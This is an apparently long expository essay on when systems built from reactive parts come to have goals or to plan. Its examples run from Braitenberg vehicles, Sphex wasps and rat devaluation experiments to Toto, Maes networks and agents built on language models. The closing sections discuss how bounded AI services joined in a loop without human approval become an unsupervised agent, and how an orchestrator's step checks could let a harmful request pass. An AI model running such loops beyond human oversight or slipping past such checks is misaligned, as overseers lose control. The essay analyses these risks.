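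*Braitenberg Vehicles*, a web page about a simulator of the machines, explains Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", which holds that it is much harder to guess a machine's structure from its behavior than to invent a structure that behaves that way. Many different machines can produce the same behavior, so an observer has to rule out the alternatives, while an inventor needs only one machine that works. Course notes from Brown University, *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* (2001), add that even someone who has the program or wiring diagram may struggle to explain how it produces the behavior.

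He also thought that people who analyze a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity (quoted in Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors*, 2015). One reason may be that an observer can easily mistake the complexity of the environment for that of the mechanism, as with the beach and Simon's ant. But people can also underestimate a mechanism. Nobody built a planner into the Sokoban networks, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that they only reacted to the board.

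### McFarland's three kinds of system

David McFarland, who studied animal behavior, distinguished three ways in which a system can reach a goal. Two blog posts, *Guilty Robots* (2009) and *Goal attaining systems* (2011), summarize the distinction from his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*:

- A goal-achieving system changes its behavior when it reaches the goal, for example by stopping. The little robot Squirt did this when its light sensor registered darkness.
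- A goal-seeking system moves toward a goal that nothing inside it represents. A marble rolling around a bowl comes to rest at the bottom.
- A goal-directed system has a representation of the goal and uses it to guide what it does.

Allen's bottom layer was goal-seeking. The robot settled in open spaces, where the pushes from obstacles were weakest, much as the marble settles at the bottom of the bowl. Its top layer was goal-directed, at least during a trip, because it stored a target and steered by the remaining distance. The retry after a stall differed from both, because no module represented the aim of getting past the obstacle. McFarland's categories therefore apply more easily to parts of Allen than to the whole robot. Brooks called the robot's behavior only "seemingly goal-directed", but he also wrote about the "desires of the upper layer".

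Shakey was goal-directed without much room for argument, since it stored its goal as a formula and worked back from it.

The thermostat is harder to classify. *Goal attaining systems* puts it in the same category as human planning because it uses feedback. In the simplest kind, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes and trips a switch. If the thermostat has a dial that moves the switching point, the dial's position stands for the desired temperature, and the mechanism uses it for that reason. By the test Bechtel applied to Watt's governor, the dial's position therefore represents a goal. If the manufacturer fixed the switching point, it is less obvious that anything in the thermostat represents a goal, although the room stays just as warm. The Brown course notes call it "a little presumptuous" to say that a furnace has a goal, but keep such language because it is useful.

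Having a goal in the strict sense thus doesn't require a world model. A thermostat with a dial and Shakey can both be goal-directed, although only Shakey could predict what its actions would do. *The Road to Wanting*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the difference with a thermometer stuck at 67°F in a house where the heating comes on below 70°F. The thermostat keeps the heating on however hot the house gets. It doesn't predict that the reading should rise, so it can't detect the fault.

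McFarland himself doubted that the science of animal behavior needs the concept of goal-directedness, according to the publisher's description of *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (Routledge, 1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers. The textbook *Understanding Intelligence* takes a similar view of tasks. If animals' behavior brings food to the nest, an observer may say that their task is to collect food, but this description summarizes the results and need not correspond to anything inside the animals.

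### Catching a ball

In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that a fielder can catch a high ball using a simpler method than predicting where it will land. The method relies on the angle between the horizontal and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. A fielder who uses it still seems to have predicted the landing spot, because they run to the right place.

Suppose somebody hits a ball straight toward the fielder, with upward speed *v* and horizontal speed *u*. The ball starts at the fielder's eye height, and there is no air resistance.

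1. After time *t*, the ball's height above eye level is *vt* − *gt*²/2, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.
2. The ball is back at eye level at time *T* = 2*v*/*g*. The height can therefore also be written as *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2.
3. For a fielder who is already at the landing point, the horizontal distance to the ball is *u*(*T* − *t*).
4. The tangent of the angle is the height divided by the distance. The factor (*T* − *t*) cancels, which leaves tan(angle) = *gt*/2*u*.

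Since *g* and *u* are constant, the tangent rises at a steady rate if the fielder is standing where the ball will land, but not if the fielder is standing elsewhere. With an upward speed of 20 meters per second, a horizontal speed of 10 meters per second, and *g* rounded to 10, the ball lands after 4 seconds, 40 meters away.

| Where the fielder stands | Tangent after 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
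|---|---|---|---|
| 10 meters too close | 0.75 | 2 | Ball is directly overhead |
| At the landing point | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 meters too far back | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

If the tangent is rising faster and faster, the fielder should run back, and if its rise is slowing, the fielder should run forward. A fielder who runs so that the tangent keeps rising steadily will meet the ball. When the ball returns to eye level, its height is zero but the tangent isn't, which is only possible if the ball's distance from the fielder is also zero. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path, so it still holds with air resistance, although the formula *gt*/2*u* does not.

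Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed people running to catch balls in the 1990s. The runners adjusted their speed so that the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation, as they saw it, rose at a nearly steady rate. They usually reached the landing point at the same time as the ball and were still moving when they got there, whereas someone who knew where the ball would land could have hurried there and waited.

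The runners could still have predicted the landing point and run there at a leisurely pace. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (2009) tested the two explanations against each other by having people catch virtual balls whose vertical motion changed in mid-flight. The catchers' movements fitted the steady-tangent rule better than they fitted a prediction of the ball's path.

The rule needs internal state, since the fielder has to compare the current angle with the angle a moment ago. But the fielder doesn't need to know the ball's speed, its distance or where it will land. An observer who said the fielder had worked out the landing point would be right about the goal but wrong about the method.

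### Choosing a song

Female crickets walk toward the song of males of their own species and usually ignore other songs. In the 1990s, Barbara Webb built a robot that behaved similarly without a separate step for recognizing the song before locating it.

1. A cricket's ears are connected by a tube, so each eardrum receives sound from outside and through the body. The two waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the direction of the sound. This works well only at about the pitch of the right song. An electronic circuit on the robot imitated the arrangement.
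2. The stronger signal made a simulated neuron on that side fire sooner, and the robot turned toward whichever side fired first.
3. The song consists of short bursts of sound. Each neuron had to recover in the gap after one burst before it could mark the start of the next. If the gaps were too short, it couldn't recover in time. If they were too long, the robot corrected its course too rarely.

The robot therefore reached the source of a song with the right pitch and rhythm but tended to miss the sources of other songs. When two loudspeakers played at once, it went to one of them, as if it had chosen. The way it steered made it selective, without any part of it identifying which song it was hearing.

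Real crickets seem to work differently from Webb's robot. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig reported in 2005 that after hearing an attractive song, a cricket would briefly steer toward sounds it normally ignored. This suggests that the cricket has a recognition process, which switches on a simple steering reflex. Webb's robot shows that selective behavior doesn't require a recognizer, but an animal can still have one.

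### Interrupting the behavior

An observer can learn more about whether a system's behavior is directed at a goal by disturbing the system than by only watching it. Philosophers have traditionally looked for persistence, where a system keeps heading for the same result after a disturbance, and plasticity, where it can reach that result in more than one way. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama similarly require a goal-directed action to compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy.

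A marble in a bowl passes a simple test of persistence because it returns to the bottom after a push. Changing a system's surroundings while it acts can therefore rule out a fixed sequence of movements, but it can't show that the system represents a goal. The robot Herbert, for example, accepted a can from a person because a can between its fingers was enough to trigger its next reflex.

One way to test for a goal is to change the situation so that the supposed goal and a simple rule would lead to different actions. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay, presents a thought experiment about a robot that finds anything blue and shoots it with a laser. This behavior ordinarily fits the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world. If somebody projects a blue hologram, a robot with that goal would shoot the projector, but this one keeps shooting at the image because it is following its program.

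Another test is to block the usual route, but a successful detour is also ambiguous. The robot Allen could leave a blocked route and try elsewhere without recording that it was blocked. A rat that takes a detour it has never used before would be stronger evidence for a map, if the experimenter has ruled out smells, sights and habits that could have guided it.

### The digger wasp

The most famous experiment of this kind involves digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*. A female stocks her burrow with paralyzed crickets as food for her young. She leaves a cricket at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out and drags it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she pulls it back to the entrance and goes inside again before dragging it in. In the usual telling, one experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never took the cricket straight in. The philosopher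 Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story well known, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behavior that only seems intelligent.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French entomologist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported the forty repetitions, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. He treated these wasps as exceptions. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, retold the story in 1963 without naming Fabre or mentioning any contrary evidence. His probable source was a popular biology book, whose paragraph on the story also described a wasp that broke the routine.

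Later trials, which Keijzer also collected, gave mixed results:

- George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days around 1900. She took her prey straight in the fifth time they moved it on the first day, the fourth time on the second, and after seven repetitions of the routine on the last.
- G. P. Baerends moved the caterpillars of a related wasp, *Ammophila*, and got up to twenty repetitions before the wasp changed her behavior.
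- Walter Teschner found a similar maximum in that species in 1959, but only three or four repetitions in another species of *Ammophila*.
- Jane Brockmann tested 31 *Sphex* wasps in a study she published in 1985. Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times and ten broke the loop. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

Going back into the burrow can also be useful. Teschner pointed out that some wasps turn around inside so that they can drag the prey in, which makes the visit part of the dragging. Wasps may also go in to check for parasites. Brockmann thought repeating the visit was almost certainly useful because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backward.

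Some of Teschner's wasps faced the same problem naturally, because their caterpillars slid down sandy slopes. One wasp lost her caterpillar six times while turning around. On the seventh attempt, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and held it with her legs as she turned.

This is good evidence against the claim that digger wasps are completely rigid, but weak evidence that they represent the goal of feeding their young. *The Road to Wanting* notes that the wasps that broke the loop might have been following a slightly higher-level rule for skipping steps when something keeps going wrong. A simple counter could implement such a rule, as in Shakey's routines, which counted their attempts and stopped when repetition didn't help.

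The experiment also tests only a small part of what a wasp does, and a wasp that gets stuck at the nest entrance can still have a useful memory of her nests. Baerends found that his wasps tended several nests at once. A wasp inspected each nest without bringing a caterpillar, then adjusted how many she brought according to the size of the larva and the food left. One inspection affected her behavior for the rest of that day and even the next. Baerends secretly changed the contents of artificial nests and showed that the wasps responded to what they found there.

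Braitenberg's warning about overestimating mechanisms needs some adjustment, because people underestimated the wasp for decades when a simple explanation appealed to them. Keijzer suggests that the wasp story survived partly because people on both sides of the debate over how much human and insect minds differ could use it.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have a more discriminating test. An animal that acts to get a result should stop once it no longer wants that result, whereas an animal that is only responding to a situation by habit may carry on.

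Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981. They used two kinds of food pellet and hungry rats.

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet. They received the other kind for free, whatever they did.
2. With the lever removed, the experimenters made one kind of pellet unpleasant by injecting the rats with lithium chloride after they ate it, which made them ill. For some rats this was the pellet they had earned, and for others it was the free one.
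3. The lever came back, but pressing it now produced nothing.

Rats that had become averse to the earned pellet pressed less often than rats that had become averse to the free one. Both groups had eaten both foods and fallen ill, so a general dislike of the box or of eating could not explain the difference.

The third step matters most because the lever delivered no pellets. If it had, a rat could have learned by trial and error to stop pressing, after tasting something disgusting. Instead, the rats apparently combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing produced this pellet and that this pellet was now bad. That is a small world model in the predictive sense, covering one action and one result.

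The lever might also have become unpleasant through its association with the pellet, without the rat predicting the result of pressing it. Dickinson and colleagues later addressed this with a rod that rats could push left for one food and right for another. When one food lost its value, the rats favored the direction that had produced the other food. Since both directions used the same rod, dislike of the object couldn't explain the choice.

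Adams also found that the effect depended on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets became unpleasant, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing at about the usual rate. Later experiments have not always reproduced this effect of long training. When it occurs, an observer who watched the rats only before the pellets changed could mistake one group for the other, since both pressed a lever and ate.

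By this test, Herbert's behavior was not directed at a goal. If the people in its laboratory had stopped wanting cans, Herbert would have gone on collecting them, because no part of it represented what a can was worth. The nearest equivalent for Shakey is to replace the typed goal. The planner would then choose different actions, even though the stored descriptions of those actions stayed the same. But unlike the rats, whose own experience changed what they wanted, Shakey couldn't determine for itself that a goal had become worthless.

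### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a formal score for how well a goal predicts behavior. They represent the goal as a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. For each level of success an agent could attain, they find the policy that reaches that level while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. The score depends on how accurately the best-fitting of these policies predicts what the agent does. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors and the proposed goal is to go through the left one. If it always goes left, the goal predicts its choice perfectly, and the score is 1 bit, the improvement over guessing at random. If it goes left nine times in ten, the score is about 0.53 bits, and if it goes left half the time, the score is zero. A robot that always goes right also scores 1 bit, because never succeeding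 is one of the attainable levels. The score is useful for judging whether the robot's success or failure is likely to be an accident. But a robot that looks up its choices in a stored table gets the same score as one that makes the same choices by planning, so the score can't show whether a robot predicts anything or represents the left door as a goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behavior or by searching for goals inside a system. It proposes studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations with many interacting agents. The paper is right that researchers must decide what counts as a goal before they can search for one. But some facts about a system's internals don't depend much on that decision. For example, when researchers altered the stored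 routes in a Sokoban network, the agent usually took a different route to the boxes, and that result holds whether or not reaching the boxes counts as its goal.

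## Whether reactive parts combined come to plan

Researchers had to search for the routes that training had stored in the Sokoban networks. Maja Mataric designed the equivalent machinery in the robot Toto by hand, so it is easier to separate what each part can do from what only the combination can do. Toto came from Brooks's laboratory and had twelve sonars and a compass. Its lowest behaviors avoided obstacles and followed walls, like those of earlier robots, but Toto could also return to a place on request.

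### A map made of behaviors

Above the wall-following layer, Toto had behaviors that used the robot's movement as well as its sonars to recognize landmarks such as walls, corridors and clutter. According to Jones (2011), summarizing a later paper by Mataric, the corridor behavior kept a measure of confidence that the robot was moving straight and checked for boundaries on either side.

The map was a further set of identical behaviors, which at first had no landmarks. As Brooks describes it, they filled in the map while the robot explored:

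1. When the robot detected a landmark, the behaviors that already had one compared it with their own.
2. If one of them matched, it became more active, which marked the robot's current position.
3. If none matched, an unused behavior took on the new landmark and formed links to the behaviors for adjacent landmarks.

Two corridors can produce the same sonar readings. Mataric therefore added expectations based on what the robot had recently passed, which helped it find its place again after getting lost. She later added a rough estimate of position.

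To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button for a landmark the robot had already visited. The behavior for that landmark sent a signal, called activation, to its neighbors, which passed it on to theirs.

Suppose there are five landmarks, with the robot at A and the goal at E. One route runs from A through B and C to E, and each stretch is 3 meters long. The other runs 8 meters from A to D and then 6 meters from D to E. Each signal carries the distance to the goal so far:

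| Step | Signals that arrive |
|---|---|
| 1 | C receives 3 from E, and D receives 6 from E |
| 2 | B receives 6 from C, and A receives 14 from D |
| 3 | A receives 9 from B |

If Toto counted only links, it would head for D, because the first signal to reach A comes from there. If it adds up distances, A replaces 14 with 9 and Toto heads for B. Mataric's *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990) says that the method finds both kinds of shortest path in time proportional to the size of the map.

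The version that counts links is a breadth-first search run backward from the goal. It examines every place one link away, then two links away, and so on, which is the order in which the signals arrive. The version with distances is closer to the Bellman-Ford algorithm, since a landmark may have to replace its first total with a shorter one. Early computer networks used a distributed form of this algorithm to route messages. Each machine stored which neighbor to use for each destination, but not the whole route.

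Each landmark in Toto's map ended up with a direction to the goal, much as one of Schoppers's universal plans gives an action for every situation. Toto did not store a whole route either. If somebody carried the robot to C, it could go on to E without a new search. If it found the way blocked, it updated the map, and the continuing signals led it another way.

At A, Toto compares two totals before it moves, each a prediction of the length of a trip it has not yet made. This is planning in the full sense, although only for routes. The behavior for B could not plan a route alone, because it has only its own landmark and its links to A and C. Toto can plan because the links it acquired by exploring store where each stretch leads, and because Mataric gave it the rule for comparing totals.

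Brooks writes in *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* that his robots had no planning module, but that an observer could see planning in the complete system. This is accurate for Toto, as long as it doesn't suggest that the planning arose without being designed. Mataric built a network that searches a map, and removing the network's links would be enough to stop Toto planning. Conradt (2008) later built a similar map for a robot, in which each place exchanged messages only with its neighbors and no process operated on the whole network.

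The method also worked on a physical robot. In *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*, Mataric describes more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, where a marker attached to the robot drew its path on the floor.

### Exploring a floor plan

Users could not send Toto to a landmark it had never encountered, because none of its behaviors represented that landmark. Stein (1991), in *Imagination and Situated Cognition*, removed this limit without adding a planner. Her version, MetaToto, photographed a floor plan and calculated what its sonars and compass would register at a given spot on it. Toto's existing routines then followed the walls of the floor plan and built a map of landmarks, as they would in the building. Afterward, the robot could drive to places it had explored only on the floor plan.

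The simulation was crude, but Stein reports that its errors were little worse than the differences between two runs of the real robot. Toto's routines already tolerated errors of that size. Stein also suggests that the robot could follow spoken directions such as "the second left" as a series of imagined sonar readings on the left side: short, long, short, long.

Stein distinguishes MetaToto's imagination from a traditional world model, because MetaToto calculates only the readings it would have at that moment and doesn't have to maintain them, though she accepts that imagination is a step toward such a model. But the floor plan, simulated sensors and simulated movements together let the system work out what it would sense if it moved, which makes them a world model in the predictive sense.

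MetaToto is a useful comparison because very little changed except the source of the reactive routines' input. The same routines that explore by driving when connected to real sensors explore in advance when connected to a model, so the foresight comes from what they are connected to.

### Passing activation between actions

Toto's links joined places. In 1989, Pattie Maes published a network whose links joined actions, so it could pursue goals other than getting somewhere. Her example was a two-handed robot that had to sand a board and spray-paint itself. In simplified form, five of its modules look like this:

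| Module | Conditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up sander | A hand is free | Sander in hand | That hand is free |
| Pick up board | A hand is free | Board in hand | That hand is free |
| Sand board | Robot working, sander and board in hand | Board sanded | Nothing |
| Pick up sprayer | A hand is free | Sprayer in hand | That hand is free |
| Paint itself | Robot working, sprayer in hand | Robot painted | Robot working |

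Other modules let the robot put things down or hold the board in a vise. Each module has an activation level, which changes at every step:

- A module gains activation for each of its conditions that currently holds.
- It gains activation if it would achieve a goal, and loses some if it would undo a goal the robot has already achieved.
- A module that can't run yet passes activation back to modules that would supply its missing conditions.
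- A module that can run passes activation forward to modules whose conditions it would supply.
- A module takes activation away from others that would undo its conditions.

The network keeps the total activation constant. It runs the most active module whose conditions all hold, if that module's activation is above a threshold. If no module qualifies, the network lowers the threshold and repeats the selection.

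In the example, the goal of a sanded board activates "Sand board". This module requires a sander and a board, which the robot has not yet picked up, so it activates the two modules that pick them up. It also reduces the activation of "Paint itself", because painting itself would put the robot out of operation. The robot therefore sands the board first, although nobody specified the order.

No module could produce this order alone. The network can produce it because of the lists of conditions and effects, which contain the same kind of information as the action descriptions in STRIPS. Unlike STRIPS, Maes's network never uses them to compute the whole situation after an action. Activation travels along one condition at a time, so the network can treat two conditions as achievable even if they can't both hold at once.

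Suppose the robot had only one hand. It could keep putting down the sander to pick up the board, then putting down the board to pick up the sander. A planner that worked through the steps in advance could find that no order of picking things up would work, and use the vise instead. Inhibition between conflicting modules makes such loops less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Toby Tyrrell tested the network in the early 1990s on a simulated animal that had to eat, drink, avoid predators, keep warm and find mates. It did clearly worse than some rival methods, including hierarchical ones. Maes's rules can set strange priorities when needs compete, partly because the network divides a goal's activation among all the modules that could achieve it. In an invented example, the animal has a hunger of 12 and a thirst of 9. If there are three kinds of food but only one pond, each eating module gets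 4 and the drinking module gets 9, so the animal drinks even though its hunger is greater. This is a serious fault in a method for choosing between needs, but it is weaker evidence about whether the network can reach a single goal in several steps.

Brooks borrowed the activation levels for Attila, a six-legged robot with 150 sensors, but mainly used them in a way modeled on hormones. Any process could raise a "condition" such as panic, on a scale from 0 to 15. By default, the level then fell by a twelfth of a unit per second, so a full-strength panic would take three minutes to fade. Combinations of these levels made some behaviors more likely to switch on. After walking over rough ground, for example, Attila was more likely to react "fearfully" when something touched its whisker.

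Attila's past changed how it reacted, so an observer might say that it was expecting trouble. Its memory also kept its behavior coherent where a robot without one might have switched back and forth. But the levels contained no information about what any action would do, so Attila could not use them to choose a safer route.

### Trees that grow backward from a goal

A behavior tree is a branching set of checks and actions that a robot runs through from the beginning many times a second. Programmers usually write these trees by hand. Michele Colledanchise, Diogo Almeida and Petter Ögren showed in 2019 how a robot can build one itself, starting from the goal.

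Suppose the goal is to have a cube on a tray. At first, the tree contains only one check, whether the cube is on the tray. Whenever a check fails, the planner looks for an action that would make it succeed and replaces the check with a small branch. The branch repeats the check and, if it fails, tests the action's conditions and then performs the action. "Put the cube down on the tray" requires the robot to be holding the cube and to be at the tray. These checks fail too, so the planner expands them in the same way. The finished tree amounts to this:

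1. If the cube is on the tray, stop.
2. If the robot is not holding the cube, drive to it and grasp it.
3. If the robot is not at the tray, drive there.
4. Put the cube down.

If somebody knocks the cube out of the gripper on the way to the tray, the second check fails on the next pass and the robot goes back for the cube. If somebody hands the robot the cube, it skips fetching it. If somebody puts the cube on the tray, the robot stops. The robot doesn't need to replan in any of these cases. Herbert had the same flexibility when a person handed it a can, but Connell had to arrange its reflexes by hand.

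The order of the checks matters. If the third came before the second, the robot would drive to the tray, find that it had no cube and set off to fetch it. As soon as it left, the check for being at the tray would fail, and it would turn back. It could repeat this forever. The method deals with such conflicts by moving the newer branch ahead of the one it interferes with.

The tree recovers from any disturbance that one of its branches covers, without predicting anything. If something new, such as a chair in the way, makes a check fail and the tree has no branch for that failure yet, the robot needs the planner and its descriptions of actions. Schoppers's planner had finished before the robot moved, but this planner stays available, so the whole system has a world model even though the running tree does not use it.

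The Director, a control system for humanoid robots, uses a related idea without building a plan first. A module may require the robot to be standing stably before it runs, and if the robot isn't, the Director gives priority to a module that can make it stable (O'Brien and Sims, 2025, *Exploring GPT-4 for Robotic Agent Strategy with Real-Time State Feedback*). This is one step of working back from a goal, and it again depends on modules having declared preconditions and effects.

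### Robots that pile up pucks

A group of robots can also coordinate without any links between their modules. In 1994, Ralph Beckers, Owen Holland and Jean-Louis Deneubourg described robots that gathered 81 scattered pucks into one pile. Each robot had a scoop at the front and followed three rules:

- If there is an obstacle ahead, turn away from it.
- If the scoop is pushing three or more pucks, back up, leaving them there, and turn in a random direction.
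- Otherwise, drive straight ahead.

A robot pushing two pucks exceeds the limit when it runs into a cluster, so it leaves its pucks there. Clusters therefore tend to grow. Robots also knock pucks off the edges, but larger clusters gain pucks from smaller ones until only one cluster is left.

The robots' behavior is an example of stigmergy because each robot responds to changes that earlier movements made to the floor. The average time to finish fell as the number of robots increased from one to three, but rose again with four and five. Robots in the larger groups spent more time avoiding each other and sometimes broke up existing clusters.

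A single robot could gather the pucks into a pile, so using several made the work faster but added no new ability. The positions of the pucks served as a memory, as markers in a maze can, but nothing in the robots or on the floor represented the result of an action before a robot took it. There was also no way to tell the robots to build the pile in a particular corner.

Other combinations do produce new behavior without foresight. Jones describes the Nerd Herd, a group of robots for which Mataric added together the outputs of four behaviors: wandering safely, gathering, spreading out and heading home. The robots flocked, which none of the four behaviors produces alone.

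Ants come closer to comparing alternatives. In a 1989 experiment, Deneubourg and others gave Argentine ants two bridges of different lengths between their nest and some food. Ants leave a scent trail and tend to follow the stronger one. Those that took the shorter bridge returned sooner, so its trail built up faster, and most of the colony came to use it. The colony had in effect compared the bridges, but only after ants had crossed both. If one bridge had led into a trap, the colony could not have avoided it until some ants had walked in.

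Programmers have turned this into a planning method by having simulated ants lay trails on a map. After many simulated trips, a robot or delivery driver can follow the best route without having tried the others. The ants follow much the same rules, but their surroundings are now a model, as with MetaToto and its floor plan.

Learning by trial and error raises a similar question. In another of Mataric's experiments, robots that already had a few basic behaviors learned when to use each one. According to Jones, groups of three or four learned to forage efficiently within 15 minutes in 95 percent of trials when they received feedback on both results and progress toward them. The figure was 60 percent with feedback on results alone and 30 percent with a standard learning method. These robots had memory, but they compared only past outcomes. One could call their stored record of past success a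 prediction, but it predicts only how successful an action will be, not what situation it will lead to. Much of the record would be useless if the goal changed.

### Memory, effects and comparison

These cases suggest that a system of reactive parts can plan only if the system as a whole has memory, information about the effects of its actions, and a way to compare outcomes before acting.

| Combination | Memory | Information about effects | Comparison before acting | Does it plan? |
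|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attila's hormones | Levels that fade | None | None | No |
| Puck-gathering robots | Positions of the pucks | None | None | No |
| Ants on two bridges | Scent trails | None | Only after trying both | No |
| Maes's network | Activation levels | Lists for each module | Indirect, through activation | In part |
| Backward-built tree with its planner | The tree | Descriptions of actions | Search for actions that would work | Yes |
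| Toto | Landmarks and links | Where each stretch leads | Totals for each route | Yes, for routes |

The hypothesis fits these examples, but this is weaker support than it seems because part of the hypothesis is true by definition. A system can't compare predicted results without some way to predict and compare them. The part that could have been false is the claim that adding more reactive parts isn't enough to produce these abilities. In these examples, they appear only where a designer put them in, although training can also produce them, as it did inside the Sokoban networks.

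The memory condition is too strong. A planner that starts afresh after every action, like the one Jonsson and Bäckström described, needs working memory while it calculates, or enough parallel circuits to do without it, but it doesn't have to keep anything from one action to the next. Toto needed lasting memory because it had to learn its map by driving around. A robot with the map built in could have used the same signals to plan its first trip. Lasting memory is still essential when a system has to learn the effects of its actions or can't currently sense something that matters.

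A counterexample would be a group of parts that had no information about the effects of actions but still solved a new problem by a route it had never tried. It would have to do so more reliably than chance and without physically trying the alternatives. Flocks, piles and scent trails don't meet this standard, however complicated they look.

### Services that add up to an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, argued that a large collection of AI services could do the work people expect of a single, general agent. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could take on new kinds of work. General ability would belong to the collection as a whole, which would not need to pursue goals of its own. The proposal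 therefore depends on how far the abilities of a combination differ from those of its parts.

Bounded services can combine into an unbounded system. Suppose one service lists possible actions, a second predicts their results, a third ranks the results and a fourth carries out the best option. None of them is an agent pursuing a long-term goal. But if a programmer connects them in a loop with a record of what has happened so far, the loop meets every condition of the hypothesis, and it plans and acts until somebody stops it.

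Drexler didn't deny that people could build agents, but claimed they could get the same abilities without doing so, for instance by having services propose plans for people to choose from. The disagreement is therefore largely about which services people will connect. Connecting them in a loop saves somebody from approving every step, which is a strong reason to do it. The danger comes from joining prediction, ranking and action without a person in between, so inspecting each service separately would not reveal it.

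Software built on language models has moved in this direction. A language model keeps nothing between prompts unless the surrounding software stores it. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, describes how developers put the model in a loop, in which software stores the task's state, prompts the model for the next step, checks that step against a policy, runs a tool and records the result. The tool descriptions list inputs, outputs and preconditions, much as Maes's modules did. Alenezi treats agency as a property of the whole system. His account of current products draws on vendors' own descriptions, so it is better evidence of how companies design these systems than of how well the systems work.

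Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that the fashionable names for these systems mostly relabel ideas that agent researchers have had for decades. This seems true of the loop, but the parts inside it have changed a great deal.

### What language models change

The modern design closest to Brooks's replaces the reflexes with language models. In *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (2025), Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues cite subsumption as an inspiration. Their modules run at the same time without a central loop, send each other messages in ordinary language and share a database of memories. If one module fails, the others continue.

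More than twenty modules controlled ALTER3, a humanoid robot, during a 14-hour experiment at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. One module summarized the ten most recent memories, another predicted what might happen next from the camera image, and another planned tasks. Three more exchanged messages with each other so that the robot would do more than react to visitors. Another could rewrite the instructions for some of the other modules.

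ALTER3 also wrote a continually updated autobiography. One passage describes a module suggesting that ALTER3 juggle flaming torches, and ALTER3 calculating the result as "73 percent spectacle, 27 percent chaos". A language model can write such a sentence without calculating anything, so the passage is weak evidence that ALTER3 compared outcomes or planned, just as a tortoise driving into its hutch was weak evidence of hunger.

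Maruyama and colleagues credit the shared memory, along with reports that monitor the modules, for keeping ALTER3's behavior coherent over long periods. They present the robot as a demonstration. Measuring how much the memory contributes would require running the same modules without it.

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town of 25 characters, each controlled by a language model. They removed parts of the characters' software and had people rank how believable the characters were in interviews. The complete version scored 29.9 on a rating scale. Without the component that drew general conclusions from memories, the score fell to 26.9. Also removing the planning component lowered it to 25.6, and removing access to all stored memories as well lowered it to 21.2. Memory therefore mattered more than planning, at least for this purpose. But a character can be believable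 without being effective, and interviews about a character's life favor memory. The language models used are also old by now.

O'Brien and Sims combined the language model GPT-4 with reactive modules on a soccer-playing humanoid robot. Every two seconds, GPT-4 received the goal, the current state and seven available tasks, such as turning on the spot, walking to the ball and kicking it, and returned the tasks to run next. The Director handled the movements. The ball started behind the robot, out of sight.

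In simulation, the robot approached and kicked the ball in all ten runs. In another test, someone pushed the robot over on its way to the ball, and it still reached the ball in all ten runs. GPT-4 did not have to plan for the fall, because a separate module with higher priority made the robot get up. When the goal was "Playing soccer", the robot scored in nine runs out of ten, but it scored in only two when the goal was "Play soccer", which a person would treat as the same goal.

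A short list of reflexes could produce much of this behavior: turn if the ball is out of sight, walk to it if it is far away, and kick it if it is close. The experiments therefore don't show that GPT-4 predicted the results of the tasks it chose. But such a list could not accept a verbal goal that its programmer had not anticipated. In one test, the goal changed after 20 seconds from approaching the ball to standing still and waving, and the robot switched successfully in every run.

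*Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, August 2026) separates the information a planner receives from the actions it is allowed to take. The planner is a language model that assigns work to a team of robots. It can propose steps but can't move anything. Just before each step, an ordinary program called the orchestrator checks whether the robot has the required skill, whether the skill's conditions hold, and whether the step comes next in the agreed sequence.

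The researchers varied the planner's information and the orchestrator's checks independently, using two simulated robots (a drone and a ground vehicle) and two real ones (a humanoid and a four-legged robot). Giving the planner descriptions of the robots' skills helped a lot, but more than 20 percent of the commands sent to the robots were still invalid unless the orchestrator checked them, in which case none were. With less information, the planner might invent a skill that doesn't exist, which is easy to catch, but with more it could choose a real skill that was wrong for the request.

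Some of the information a plan needs is not available when the planner writes the plan. For example, the ground vehicle's destination may not be known until the drone has finished searching. The orchestrator fills in the destination from the current state, which a planner that ran only once could not do. Unlike the behavior trees, the orchestrator also halts the mission if a step fails.

This design is close to what Drexler had in mind, because the planner has no power to act. But Liu and colleagues never removed the planner, so their results don't show how much it contributes. In their prototype, the planner chose among a few prepared workflows, which may require little prediction. The orchestrator checks only whether each step is possible and permitted, so those checks alone would let through a harmful request whose steps are all valid.

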